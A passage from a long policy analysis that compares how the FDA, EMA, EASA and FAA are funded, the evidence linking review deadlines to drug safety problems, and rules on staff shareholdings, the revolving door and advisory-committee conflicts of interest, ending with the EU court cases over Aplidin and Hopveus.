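The EMA relies on companies for funding even more than the FDA does. Fees and charges supply about nine-tenths of its budget, and the EU contributes most of the rest. The European Parliament and the member states set the amounts in a 2024 regulation, which has applied since January 2025, based on estimates of what each kind of work costs. Legislation also sets the time limit for an assessment. Unlike the FDA, the EMA doesn't negotiate a package of fees and promises with companies every five years.

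The EMA passes part of each fee to the national agencies whose staff carry out the assessments. Unlike the FDA, these agencies may compete for applicants. Under a separate European procedure, in which countries recognise one another's authorisations, a company can choose which national agency leads the assessment. Abraham and Lewis, in *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000), argued that agencies competed for this work by offering quick reviews. An agency that needs the fees and fears losing applicants has a reason to please them, even without an explicit deal.

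EASA gets more than half of its income from fees and charges. The European Commission sets these fees, which are meant to cover the cost of certification, while EU money pays mainly for writing rules and checking on national authorities. EASA doesn't commit to a general deadline for certifying airliners. Manufacturers are under some of the time pressure, because an application for a large aircraft normally expires after five years, and the company may then have to meet newer rules.

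The FAA charges an American manufacturer no fee for a type certificate. Most of its money comes from a trust fund that Congress finances with taxes on airline tickets, freight and fuel, so passengers pay for much of the certification work. The rest comes from general taxation. Manufacturers therefore don't pay their regulator directly, but the FAA depends on annual budgets. During the government shutdown of 2018–19, the FAA sent thousands of safety staff home before recalling many of them.

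| Body | Who pays | Who sets the amount | What it promises on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (drugs) | Companies 77%, taxpayers 23% | Congress, after talks between the FDA and industry | Goals in a letter, renewed every five years |
| EMA | Companies, about nine-tenths | EU legislators | A limit in law, with pauses |
| EASA | Companies more than half, then mainly the EU | European Commission | No general deadline |
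| FAA | Passengers and other aviation taxpayers, then general taxpayers | Congress | No general deadline |

The FAA charges Boeing no certification fee, yet after it certified the 737 MAX it faced years of accusations that it had been too close to the company. This suggests that fees may not be the main threat to a regulator's independence. A regulator that can't afford enough engineers may rely more on the manufacturer's own.

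### Did the fees speed up reviews?

Drug reviews became much faster after 1992. The Chamber of Commerce says the average review took more than 29 months that year, while the current median is 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber is a business lobby, and comparing an average with a median exaggerates the fall if a few reviews took much longer than the rest. But the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found a similar pattern in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). The median for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

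The improvement probably had more to do with the number of staff than with who paid them. Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, related review times to the FDA's staffing and funding over several decades. They found that more staff meant faster approvals, and that it mattered little whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. If they are right, Congress could have achieved most of the speedup by funding the extra staff with taxes.

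Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh the benefit of faster access to drugs against the harm in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*. They estimated how much sooner drugs reached patients because of PDUFA, then used sales data to value the earlier access. They estimated that patients and companies together gained between $14 billion and $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. For the harm, they counted drugs that companies submitted under the first two rounds of PDUFA and later withdrew for safety reasons. Their extreme upper limit was 56,000 years of life lost.

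Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is more than twice the highest estimate of the harm. That harm estimate may be too high because it includes damage those drugs might have done without PDUFA, but it also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings. The benefit estimates depend on how fast reviews would have become without the law, which nobody can observe. The study is good evidence that faster review was worth having, but it doesn't show that reviewers needed deadlines to achieve it.

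Simple comparisons of drug safety before and after the 1992 act are also inconclusive. The General Accounting Office found that companies had withdrawn similar shares of new drugs from both periods, 3.10 per cent of those approved in 1985–92 and 3.47 per cent of those approved in 1993–2000. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues, 2014) covers 748 drugs. Within up to sixteen years of follow-up, about 27 in every 100 drugs approved after the act had been withdrawn or received a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 21 in every 100 approved before it. However, the FDA's power and willingness to demand warnings also changed over those decades, so some of the increase may reflect better monitoring.

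### Approvals just before the deadline

A better test is to compare drugs that the FDA approved under the same law but at different times relative to the review deadline. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the last weeks before the deadlines after PDUFA began. It then compared drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

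In the original paper, drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning. Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates were very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and maintained that the association still held. Anyone who quotes 5.5 as an established figure is relying on the version from before that correction. The dispute also shows that a result based on a handful of withdrawn drugs can be fragile.

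Difficult reviews don't seem to fully explain why drugs approved just before their deadlines had more safety problems. A drug with a troubling side effect takes longer to review, so it is more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause problems later, even if the reviewers did everything properly. But the comparison group included drugs that missed their deadlines and took even longer. If difficulty explained everything, those drugs should have had the worst safety record, and they did not.

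In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and colleagues (2012) again found more withdrawals, serious warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from advisory committees suggested that deadlines reduced discussion late in a review. This could plausibly cause harm, because that is when reviewers argue about warnings and doses.

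Other researchers have since found much the same pattern with different data. Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Products approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.05. Products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. The quickly reviewed products may have been the easy cases, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that speed alone makes drugs dangerous.

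*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. It suggests that officials were trying to finish pending work before these informal deadlines. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of serious harm, including deaths, though such reports are an imperfect measure because drugs with more users tend to have more of them. No company had paid for a decision before Christmas, so a fee can't easily explain the pattern.

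### Fees or deadlines

The evidence of harm is stronger for deadlines than for fees. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), a company pays the same whether the FDA approves or refuses its drug, the FDA's total fee revenue doesn't depend on the number of approvals, and extra staff appear to speed up reviews regardless of who pays them. Several studies have linked approvals close to a deadline to later safety problems. None of these studies was an experiment, and the best-known one had to be corrected, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

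The Chamber of Commerce reports current median approval times of 12 and 8 months. These match the ten-month and six-month goals plus the 60 days allowed for accepting an application, so a typical approval now seems to arrive at the deadline. Staff may be planning their work sensibly around a known date, or many of them may be finishing in a hurry.

Fees still matter indirectly, because deadlines are part of what companies negotiate for in the American system. A legislature could separate fees from deadlines by setting time limits itself, as the EU does, and by fixing a multi-year budget that companies pay for but don't negotiate. It would also help to let reviewers extend a deadline for a safety question without asking the applicant, and to publish how often they do. Removing deadlines would be a mistake if Philipson and his colleagues are even roughly right, since patients waited more than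 two years for many drugs when the FDA had too few staff and no dates to meet.

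## Rules for officials and the move between regulator and industry

User fees go to the agency, so a reviewer earns the same salary whether a drug succeeds or fails. But the decision may affect the reviewer's savings and next job, so licensing bodies have rules about both. These rules start in an official's first month and continue after the official leaves.

### Disclosure and shares

FDA employees in posts that require confidential disclosure must list their financial interests within 30 days of starting and again every year, according to FDA's *Fact Sheet* on prohibited interests. Junior staff generally report only the holdings the agency forbids. The ethics office can use these reports to identify which shares to order someone to sell, since disclosure alone doesn't remove a conflict of interest.

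The FDA forbids employees, their spouses and their minor children to own shares in any company that made at least 10 per cent of its previous year's sales from products the agency regulates. The ban also covers start-ups that have no sales but work mainly in a regulated field. It can apply to makers of fluoride toothpaste, antiperspirants and dandruff shampoos, which all count as drugs according to the FDA's *CDER Hiring Fact Sheet for Prospective Employees 2023* (2023).

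Employees may still invest in funds that don't concentrate on regulated companies, and those who file no disclosure report may hold less than $15,000 in a regulated company under certain conditions. A former drug company scientist can keep a company pension unless keeping it would mean withdrawing from central parts of the new job. When the agency makes employees sell investments, the government can let them postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in US government debt or a diversified fund. Otherwise, a recruit with valuable old shares might face a large tax bill for joining.

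The FAA adopted its own ban on owning aviation stocks after auditors in 1975 found such stocks in a substantial share of the employee disclosure reports they checked. The ban covers staff of every grade, their spouses and their minor children, and applies to airlines, aircraft manufacturers and parts suppliers, according to the FAA's *Notification to Applicants and New Employees* (2022). The FAA also put General Electric on its list of prohibited investments because the company made jet engines, among many other products. A Department of Transportation (2001) amendment allows officials to waive the ban.

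Bans on owning shares in regulated companies also cover staff who are unlikely to affect safety, such as an FAA accountant with a few airline shares. However, they spare the agency from judging each holding separately, and they keep specialists available. If three reviewers understand a rare disease and one has to withdraw because of shares, the agency loses a third of its expertise on that application.

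### Recusal and job talks

Section 208 of the US criminal code covers interests that the share bans miss. It forbids officials from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, minor child or business partner. The ban also covers the finances of any outside organisation where the official is a director or employee, and of anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job, according to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a summary from the government's ethics office.

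An FDA reviewer who is discussing a job at Pfizer must not work on Pfizer's applications. This rule doesn't apply to a reviewer who would like to work at Pfizer but hasn't yet spoken to anyone there. That reviewer may have just as much reason to make a good impression, but an ethics office can't require people to disclose that they hope to work for a company.

### Limits after departure

Section 207 of the same code mainly restricts former officials from contacting or appearing before the government on someone else's behalf. None of its provisions stops anyone from taking a job, according to the ethics office's *18 U.S.C. § 207*. The European rules are broader but depend more on the agency's discretion.

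| Rule | Who it covers | How long | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 207 | Officials who worked personally and substantially on a matter | Permanently | Forbids representing others to the government on that matter |
| Section 207 | Officials responsible for a matter in their last year of service | Two years | Forbids representing others on that matter |
| FAA inspector rule | Inspectors and their supervisors | Two years | Forbids operators they oversaw to use them as representatives before the FAA |
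| Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations | EU agency staff | Two years | Makes them report new work, which the agency may forbid or restrict |
| Article 16 | Senior EU staff | One year | Forbids lobbying their former institution, in principle |

The FAA rule came out of a safety failure. Between June 2006 and March 2007, an airline flew 46 Boeing 737s on almost 60,000 flights without mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks. The government's inspector general concluded that the FAA office overseeing the airline had become too close to it. AVweb's *FAA Restricts “Revolving Door” For Inspectors* identifies the airline as Southwest.

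An airline may hire its former inspector the day after they leave the FAA as a pilot, mechanic or instructor, but it can't use that person to deal with the agency for two years, according to FAA's *Restrictions on Operators Employing Former Flight Standards Service Aviation Safety Inspectors* (2011). AVweb overstated the rule when it reported that inspectors would have to wait two years before an airline could offer them a job. The FAA worried mainly that former inspectors would put pressure on friends in their old office. It already had a matching rule for new inspectors, who may not oversee a former employer for two years.

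The 2011 inspector rule probably cost the industry very little. No airline, trade association or union commented on the proposal. Of the 148 inspectors outside headquarters who left between October 2008 and September 2009, 108 retired and 17 resigned, so the rule could have affected at most 125 people, and the FAA expected the real number to be much smaller. The rule applied to airlines, repair stations and flight schools but not to aircraft manufacturers. Congress set a similar two-year limit for manufacturers in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes.

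### Advice behind the scenes

Suppose an FDA reviewer recommends approving a drug, resigns, and joins the company that makes it. The company now wants approval to sell the drug for a second disease. The former reviewer never contacts the FDA, but tells colleagues at the company which officials will be sceptical, which objections to expect and how to word the replies.

Section 207 permits a former reviewer to work behind the scenes for a company, because the reviewer isn't representing anyone to the government. BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* describes emails, obtained under a freedom of information request, in which the FDA's ethics staff told two departing officials that they could do this. Both had worked on covid-19 vaccine approvals and were leaving for jobs at Moderna. The advice was legally correct, and the emails don't show that either official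 had favoured Moderna while at the FDA.

Congress could close this gap, as it already has in another field. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment*, former officials may not even advise anyone on a trade or treaty negotiation for one year after leaving if they took a substantial part in it during their last year. A similar limit for drug reviews would be harder to enforce than a ban on meetings, because the FDA can see who attends a meeting but not who drafted the company's slides. It would still give honest former employees and careful companies a reason not to work together this way.

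EU agencies can already prohibit such advice under Article 16. In practice, they rely heavily on what former officials tell them.

### Thomas Lönngren's move into consulting

Thomas Lönngren ran the EMA for ten years and left on 31 December 2010. Three days earlier he wrote to the chairman of its management board that he planned to start a consultancy in health care and pharmaceuticals and might join company boards. The chairman replied on 11 January that the agency had no objections, given Lönngren's assurances that there would be no conflict of interest.

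The agency looked at the matter again after press reports and information from third parties. In February Lönngren listed his new activities, which included advising NDA, a consultancy that helped drug companies with regulation, sitting on the board of the Australian research company CBio, and working with a venture capital firm. He said he would not advise on NDA's regulatory work for particular products, and his lawyers argued that his subject at NDA, the economics of health care, had never been part of his job at the EMA.

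The European Medicines Agency's *Joint Committee Opinion n.1/2011 of 8 March 2011* (2011) records that an internal committee based its view of the case on the information Lönngren provided and relied on him to have made it complete. The committee recommended that for two years he should hold no managerial or executive role in a drug company and give no advice on matters within the EMA's remit. The board also ruled out consultative roles in drug companies and any professional contact with the agency's staff or scientific committees, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Decision of the Management Board under Article 16 of the Staff Regulations* (2011). Within those limits, the board allowed him to keep the work he had listed.

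Campaigners later found company records showing that a consultancy was set up on 2 November 2010 and that Lönngren became a director eight days later, while he still ran the EMA. The BMJ's *Lobby groups call for closure of “revolving door” between drug regulators* (2011) reports that the campaigners also objected to NDA because six of the ten members of its advisory board were former regulators.

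The EMA accepted a general assurance from Lönngren, its most senior official, and asked for details only after outsiders raised the matter. Under Article 16, the agency had 30 working days to respond to a notification, and silence counted as consent, so it could have approved a vague notice simply by not replying. None of this is evidence that Lönngren favoured any company as director.

The EU tightened its rules in 2013 by adding a one-year ban on senior officials lobbying on matters they handled in their last three years, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EU Staff Regulations adopted* (2013). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has become stricter too. When its head of legal affairs, Stefano Marino, planned to join the law firm DLA Piper in 2024, the agency immediately took him off its contract with the firm. It barred him from professional contact with its staff for two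 years and from cases he had handled indefinitely, according to the EMA's *Outcome of the assessment of declared occupational activities after leaving the service* (2024).

European Medicines Agency (EMA) officials told investigators in January 2026 that the agency had still never prohibited anyone's new job outright, according to a meeting report by the European Ombudsman (2026), who oversees the conduct of EU bodies. They said that most departing staff retire, and that senior staff had mainly applied to do voluntary or academic work. The agency now treats consultancies as part of the pharmaceutical industry, which makes it harder to argue that advising one is different from advising a drug company. But it investigates whether former staff obey its conditions only when it receives a specific warning.

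Article 16 also binds EASA's staff. The Ombudsman's inquiry covered 15 agencies, including EASA and the EMA, and ended in April 2026 with no further inquiries into any of them. The Ombudsman then issued guidelines recommending clear instructions and regular training for staff and board members, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman urges EU agencies to close revolving door gaps in conflict policies*.

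### Two theories of the revolving door

All these rules assume that the prospect of an industry job makes officials lenient. A drug reviewer who wants to work for a company would avoid annoying it, and the company would reward cooperative reviewers with jobs. No one would have to propose a deal, because each side can see what the other wants.

A rival theory predicts that the hope of a job in industry makes officials stricter. Employers want people who understand the rules and can find weaknesses in an application, and an official can demonstrate both by being strict. A reviewer who approves everything gives a future employer little evidence of skill. If this theory is right, the hope of a better job makes officials work harder, and banning such jobs would remove a useful incentive.

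Some evidence from finance supports the second theory. Law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, tend to hire its harsher prosecutors. Studies of bank examiners have generally not found signs of capture either. Results vary between agencies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), so neither theory is safe to apply to drug or aircraft regulation without checking who hires the officials and what those employers can observe.

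### Cancer-drug reviewers

Two doctors, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, identified 55 people who had reviewed new drugs for cancer and blood diseases at the FDA between 2001 and 2010. They traced the reviewers' later jobs through staff records, LinkedIn, scientific papers and company websites. Of the 55, 27 still worked at the FDA and 15 had taken jobs with drug companies or consulted for them (Mezher 2016, *FDA and the Public Interest*).

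That is 27 per cent of the group. Bien and Prasad couldn't find out where eight of the reviewers worked, and if all eight had gone to industry, the share would be 42 per cent. At either figure, a reviewer in this field could reasonably see industry as a possible next employer.

The study didn't examine the reviewers' decisions, so it can't show whether the 15 were more lenient than the 27 who stayed, or whether they treated their future employers differently from other companies. It found no impropriety, according to The Scientist's *Q&A* with Prasad, who thought the prospect of an industry career might make reviewers "more likely to want to be agreeable". His guess is plausible, but the career figures would also fit the theory that companies hire demanding reviewers. The sample is also small and covers one specialty, in which companies were developing many new drugs and had good reason to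 want experts.

### Patent examiners

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies patent examiners' decisions as well as their careers. It uses data on just over a million US patent applications and traces which examiners later joined the law firms that file them. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random among the examiners in each technical unit, so examiners couldn't easily choose strong applications from firms they liked.

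The study compared how often patent examiners granted applications from the firm that later hired them with how often they granted applications from other firms, adjusting for each firm's usual success rate. The grant rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher for the future employer, so an examiner who granted 65 of 100 applications from other firms would grant about 73 or 74 of 100 similar ones from the future employer. Analyses with fewer controls gave differences of up to 11.9 points.

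This doesn't prove that examiners were trying to win jobs. An examiner might have a good experience with a firm, approve more of its applications for that reason, and later apply to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for leniency towards firms that never hired the examiner but might have done. They found that:

- grant rates were 5 points higher for other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer;
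- examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, where they were also more likely to find work, while examiners who stayed showed no such pattern;
- the favour to future employers was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and smaller in recessions.

Admiration for one firm's work does not easily explain all three results. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker applications. This is strong evidence that job prospects can influence official decisions, even without an explicit deal. It also shows the main weakness of Section 208, because much of the leniency went to firms that the examiner may never have contacted about a job.

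The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to drugs or aircraft. Junior patent examiners decide many cases almost alone, and their supervisors often approve the decisions with little scrutiny. Leniency would be harder to hide at the FDA, where several senior officials read each drug reviewer's evaluation, and a rigorous review would better advertise the reviewer's skill. But one drug decision can be worth far more to a company than one patent, and a small change in the wording of a warning could be valuable without attracting much attention.

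### The cost of strict rules

Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their findings don't by themselves justify limits on later employment. Such limits could deter talented people from joining the patent office, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

By their figures, a patent examiner earns up to about $104,000 after two years, while a new patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000. A two-year ban on making that move could therefore cost an examiner up to $112,000 in lost pay. To compensate an examiner who planned to stay for three years, the patent office would have to pay about $37,000 more a year, or over a third of the salary. The loss would be smaller for examiners without a law degree and for anyone who could find other well-paid work during the ban.

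There is little direct evidence on how many good candidates the FDA or FAA loses because of its share bans and job limits. The concern that these rules deter good candidates is still reasonable, because qualified people are scarce. A licensing body that excludes anyone who has worked or will work in industry may end up with officials who have no conflicts of interest but can't tell when a company's argument is wrong. It would then have to rely more on part-time outside experts who have industry ties themselves.

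EU law also limits how strict the rules can be. Work is a fundamental right, so any restriction on former staff has to be necessary and proportionate, as the European Ombudsman acknowledges. Many EMA employees have temporary contracts and will need another job afterwards, and the agency says it tries not to restrict their careers more than necessary.

Narrow rules interfere least with recruitment. Most recruits would lose little from a ban on owning shares if they could move their savings into a diversified fund without an immediate tax bill. A two-year ban on advising anyone about a product the official personally reviewed would close the gap in Section 207 and leave nearly every industry job open. A ban on working for any drug company would do more to discourage leniency towards prospective employers, but the agency would probably have to pay much higher salaries to keep attracting qualified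 people.

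## Outside experts with industry ties

Leading specialists often have industry ties because companies need doctors with enough patients to fill their trials, and they pay well-known researchers to help design them. Doctors also learn things from this work that are useful to a licensing body, such as which side effects are hard to manage and which measurements are unreliable.

Full-time officials can sell their shares and stop consulting when they join an agency. A professor who advises the FDA for a few days a year won't give up a research career for it, so the agency needs other ways to handle conflicts of interest. It can disclose the professor's industry tie and allow full participation, or let the professor speak but not vote. It can require recusal from one product or exclude the professor from all its work. It can also grant a waiver, which is permission to take part despite a declared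 conflict.

All of these measures deal with interests that an expert can list on a form. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter of a National Academies study of FDA committees, treats "intellectual bias" as a separate problem. A scientist who has argued for twenty years that a class of drugs doesn't work may have no money at stake and still be unable to judge a new drug in that class fairly.

### How the FDA screens a committee member

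Suppose the FDA wants a university cardiologist to join an advisory committee meeting on a new heart drug. The cardiologist owns $30,000 of shares in the drug's maker, which also funds research at the university. The screening runs as follows:

1. The FDA appoints the cardiologist as a special government employee, a temporary official who is subject to Section 208, the criminal law on officials' financial interests.
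2. Before the meeting, the cardiologist lists any interests that might conflict with its topic on Form 3410 and sends it to the agency, according to FDA's *Introduction to Conflicts of Interest* (2024). The university's interests count too.
3. FDA staff check whether the meeting could affect any of these interests. If it could, the cardiologist needs a waiver from the FDA to take part.
4. Officials may grant the waiver if they certify that the need for the cardiologist's services outweighs the potential conflict. They can allow a vote or only participation in the discussion.
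5. The agency publishes the type, nature and size of the interest on its website, with its reasons for the waiver, as the US Code requires in the text published by GPO, the government's printer.

Under guidance that the FDA issued in 2008 and still used in 2024, someone whose disqualifying interests, including those of a spouse and minor children, exceed $50,000 generally can't take part, however much the agency needs them. The university's funding doesn't count towards this limit, so the cardiologist could still get a waiver.

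Section 208 doesn't cover most ties that have ended. If the cardiologist's consulting contract with the company expired two months ago, there may be no financial interest left to waive. A separate ethics rule, Section 502, deals with the appearance of a conflict. Under the agency's draft guidance, *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations*, officials weigh the government's interest in having the member take part against the concern that a reasonable person might question the agency's integrity.

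The FDA publishes the conflicts it waives under Section 208 but not the ones it considers under Section 502, as CSPI (2024), a consumer group, complained in testimony to the agency. The difference is large. Hayes, in *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, reports that members of the FDA's cancer drugs committee have only rarely declared financial conflicts since 2007, but also cites an analysis of 385 FDA committee meetings, 27 per cent of which had at least one voting member with a past financial tie. Publishing these ties would take little extra work, since the agency already collects much of the information.

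### Changes since 2025

An FDA committee usually includes an industry representative alongside a dozen or so independent experts. The representative has no vote and is supposed to speak for the industry as a whole rather than for one employer, according to MedTech Dive.

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would limit the appointment of regulated companies' employees to its advisory committees. There is a large exception, since a 1997 law requires each committee to have an industry member, according to pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees*. Company employees may also still present their views to committees (PharmTech, 2025). Genevieve Kanter, a researcher who has studied committee votes, told BioSpace in *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* that the harder problem was the scientific members' industry ties, which the directive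 didn't address.

The FDA has also begun to seek advice outside its advisory committee system and that system's rules on published waivers. In July 2025 it held panels of hand-picked experts on hormone treatment for menopause and on antidepressants in pregnancy. That September George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from committee votes on individual drugs. Strict rules for committee members do little good if officials can get their advice from people those rules don't cover.

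### Do ties change votes?

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida, Stine and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but only 1 per cent of members withdrew. Nineteen per cent of the consulting arrangements were worth more than $10,000, and 23 per cent of the research contracts and grants exceeded $100,000.

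They then recounted the votes at 76 meetings on particular products, leaving out everyone with a conflict. Most margins became less favourable to the drug, but the majority never switched sides. This is only partly reassuring, because the recount removes those people's votes but not the influence of what they said beforehand. A respected specialist may have persuaded several colleagues who had no conflict.

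*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter 2014) studied 1,379 committee members over 15 years, covering almost 16,000 votes from about 380 meetings, according to The Milbank Quarterly. Compared with members who had no ties, members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it, and those who sat on advisory boards only for that company had about five times the odds. If a member without ties had an even chance of voting yes, the chances for these two groups would be about 60 and 83 per cent.

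Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias. They may depend less on any one company, or they may be the specialists whom every company wants to hire. A rule based only on each expert's total industry income could therefore exclude the wrong people, since someone with small contracts from six companies may earn more than someone who relies on one.

Even the result for exclusive ties might not be due to money. A company is likely to invite doctors who already favor its drug onto its advisory board, and they would probably have voted for it anyway. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest* compares people who had chosen their ties, so it can't separate the two explanations.

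Other work gives less support to the idea that ties make members lenient. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow measure of a conflict. With a broader measure, conflicted members were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics were more strongly related to their votes than conflicts were. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) explains that such comparisons are hard to interpret because members with industry ties may also have more expertise. If a drug is good and only the best-informed members can tell, those members will vote for it more often and look biased in a simple count.

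The case for excluding experts who work only for the applicant is fairly strong, but the evidence for excluding everyone with any industry tie is weak.

### Payments after the vote

Disclosure forms completed before a meeting can't list payments made afterwards. In *Hidden conflicts?* (2018), an investigation for Science, the journalist Charles Piller used a federal database of company payments to doctors to check for payments to 107 physicians who had voted on FDA committees. The committees had advised on 28 drugs that the agency approved between 2008 and 2014.

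Over nearly four years, 40 of the 107 received more than $10,000 in later payments or research support from the makers of drugs their committees had backed, or from competitors. Twenty-six of them received more than $100,000, and seven received more than $1 million. Much of the largest sums was research funding, which pays for trials and staff and isn't simply income for the doctor.

The payments don't prove that anyone voted in the hope of a reward. Companies want leading specialists for their trials and the FDA wants them for its committees, so many of the same people would have been paid however they voted. But an adviser who expects such work has much the same incentive as an official hoping for an industry job. A licensing body could ask advisers to accept no personal fees from the applicant for a year after a vote, while still allowing research grants to their universities. Some specialists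 would refuse to serve on those terms, though probably fewer than if the ban covered research too.

### Why disclosure alone can fail

Disclosure is the least disruptive response to a conflict of interest because no adviser has to be excluded. It works if the people who hear the advice can correct for the bias, and if the adviser behaves no worse after disclosing the conflict.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested advice with and without disclosure of the adviser's conflict of interest. Volunteers estimated the value of coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers examined each jar closely and sent the estimators a suggested figure. Estimators earned money for accuracy. Some advisers also earned money when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only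 some estimators about this second arrangement.

| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded accuracy | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| Rewarded high guesses, undisclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| Rewarded high guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Estimators discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but advisers had raised it by $4. Individual guesses were further from the truth than without disclosure, and the estimators earned less. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and may feel freer to do so once they have given a warning.

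Estimating the value of a jar of coins is very different from evaluating a drug trial, and FDA advisers have professional reputations to protect. Still, when committee members learn that a colleague consults for the applicant, nobody tells them how much to discount the colleague's advice, and the estimators had the same problem. Disclosure to an ethics office is more useful because the office can exclude the adviser.

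### Aplidin: does a hospital count as a drug company?

Two European court cases tested how far that power to exclude people has to go. Each began when a company complained about the experts after the EU refused its drug.

The Spanish company PharmaMar applied in 2016 to sell Aplidin for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The EMA's medicines committee recommended refusal, and PharmaMar asked it to reconsider. The committee consulted an advisory group on cancer and again recommended refusal. The European Commission refused to authorise the drug in July 2018.

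PharmaMar objected to two professors in the advisory group who worked at a university institute linked to a hospital. The hospital controlled a cell therapy centre that met the EMA's definition of a pharmaceutical company. One professor had chaired the group's meeting, and the other had declared work on rival drugs. In 2020 the General Court, the EU's lower court, treated the whole hospital as a pharmaceutical company and annulled the refusal.

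Germany and Estonia appealed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that ruling in its *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023*. Estonia had explained that its only university hospital, in Tartu, employed 4,656 people, of whom four made medicines. At the Charité in Berlin, at most 100 of 20,900 employees worked in commercial manufacturing. Under the lower court's reading, the EMA would have had to treat every employee of both hospitals as drug company staff.

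The judges held that university hospitals exist mainly for care, teaching and research, and that excluding all their staff could leave the EMA short of experts, especially on rare diseases. People who work for or with a hospital's drug-making unit still can't advise the agency. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the second professor's work on rival drugs was a problem.

### Hopveus: does work on a rival drug count?

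The answer to that question came from a case about Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence. The French company D & A Pharma applied to sell it in 2018, and the Commission refused the application in 2020 after the EMA re-examined it. One member of the expert group that the EMA consulted was leading a European Phase 3 trial of AD 04, another company's drug for the same condition. A second member worked as a consultant for two drug companies.

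The General Court found no conflict of interest. It reasoned that AD 04 was for patients who wanted to drink less and Hopveus for those who wanted to stop, so the two did not compete. It also gave weight to the fact that the group had reached its conclusions collectively and that D & A Pharma had identified no statement by either expert that showed bias.

In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the Court of Justice rejected each of these arguments. A doctor might move the same patient from one drug to the other as the illness changed, so the lower court should have considered whether the drugs could compete. A collective opinion doesn't remove the influence of a member with a conflict, who may have swayed the others. The applicant can't reasonably be expected to prove bias when the group's discussions are confidential. EU bodies must offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate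 doubt", regardless of how the experts actually behaved.

The court concluded that someone leading a company's trial can't join an expert group re-examining a rival product, because the company could profit from a refusal. The same applies to a consultant on a rival product. An expert who is too harsh on an applicant can serve a competitor's interests, though American debates usually concern experts who might be too lenient.

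The court finally annulled the refusal of Hopveus because the EMA had assembled a special group when its own guidelines required it to consult its standing group on psychiatry, not because of the impartiality ruling.

The Commission then revoked its refusal of Aplidin too, because one of the experts had worked on a rival drug. That expert had complied with the EMA's rules at the time, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 28.6.2024* (2024). The EMA reassessed Aplidin and again recommended refusal. In the main study, which had 255 patients, the drug delayed worsening of the disease by only about a month and caused more severe side effects, according to the EMA's *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Aplidin (plitidepsin)* (2025). PharmaMar withdrew its application in July 2025, seven years after the first refusal.

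The second assessment suggests that the conflicted expert probably had not changed the result, although an agency may also be reluctant to contradict itself. The conflict still led to years of litigation and a repeated review.

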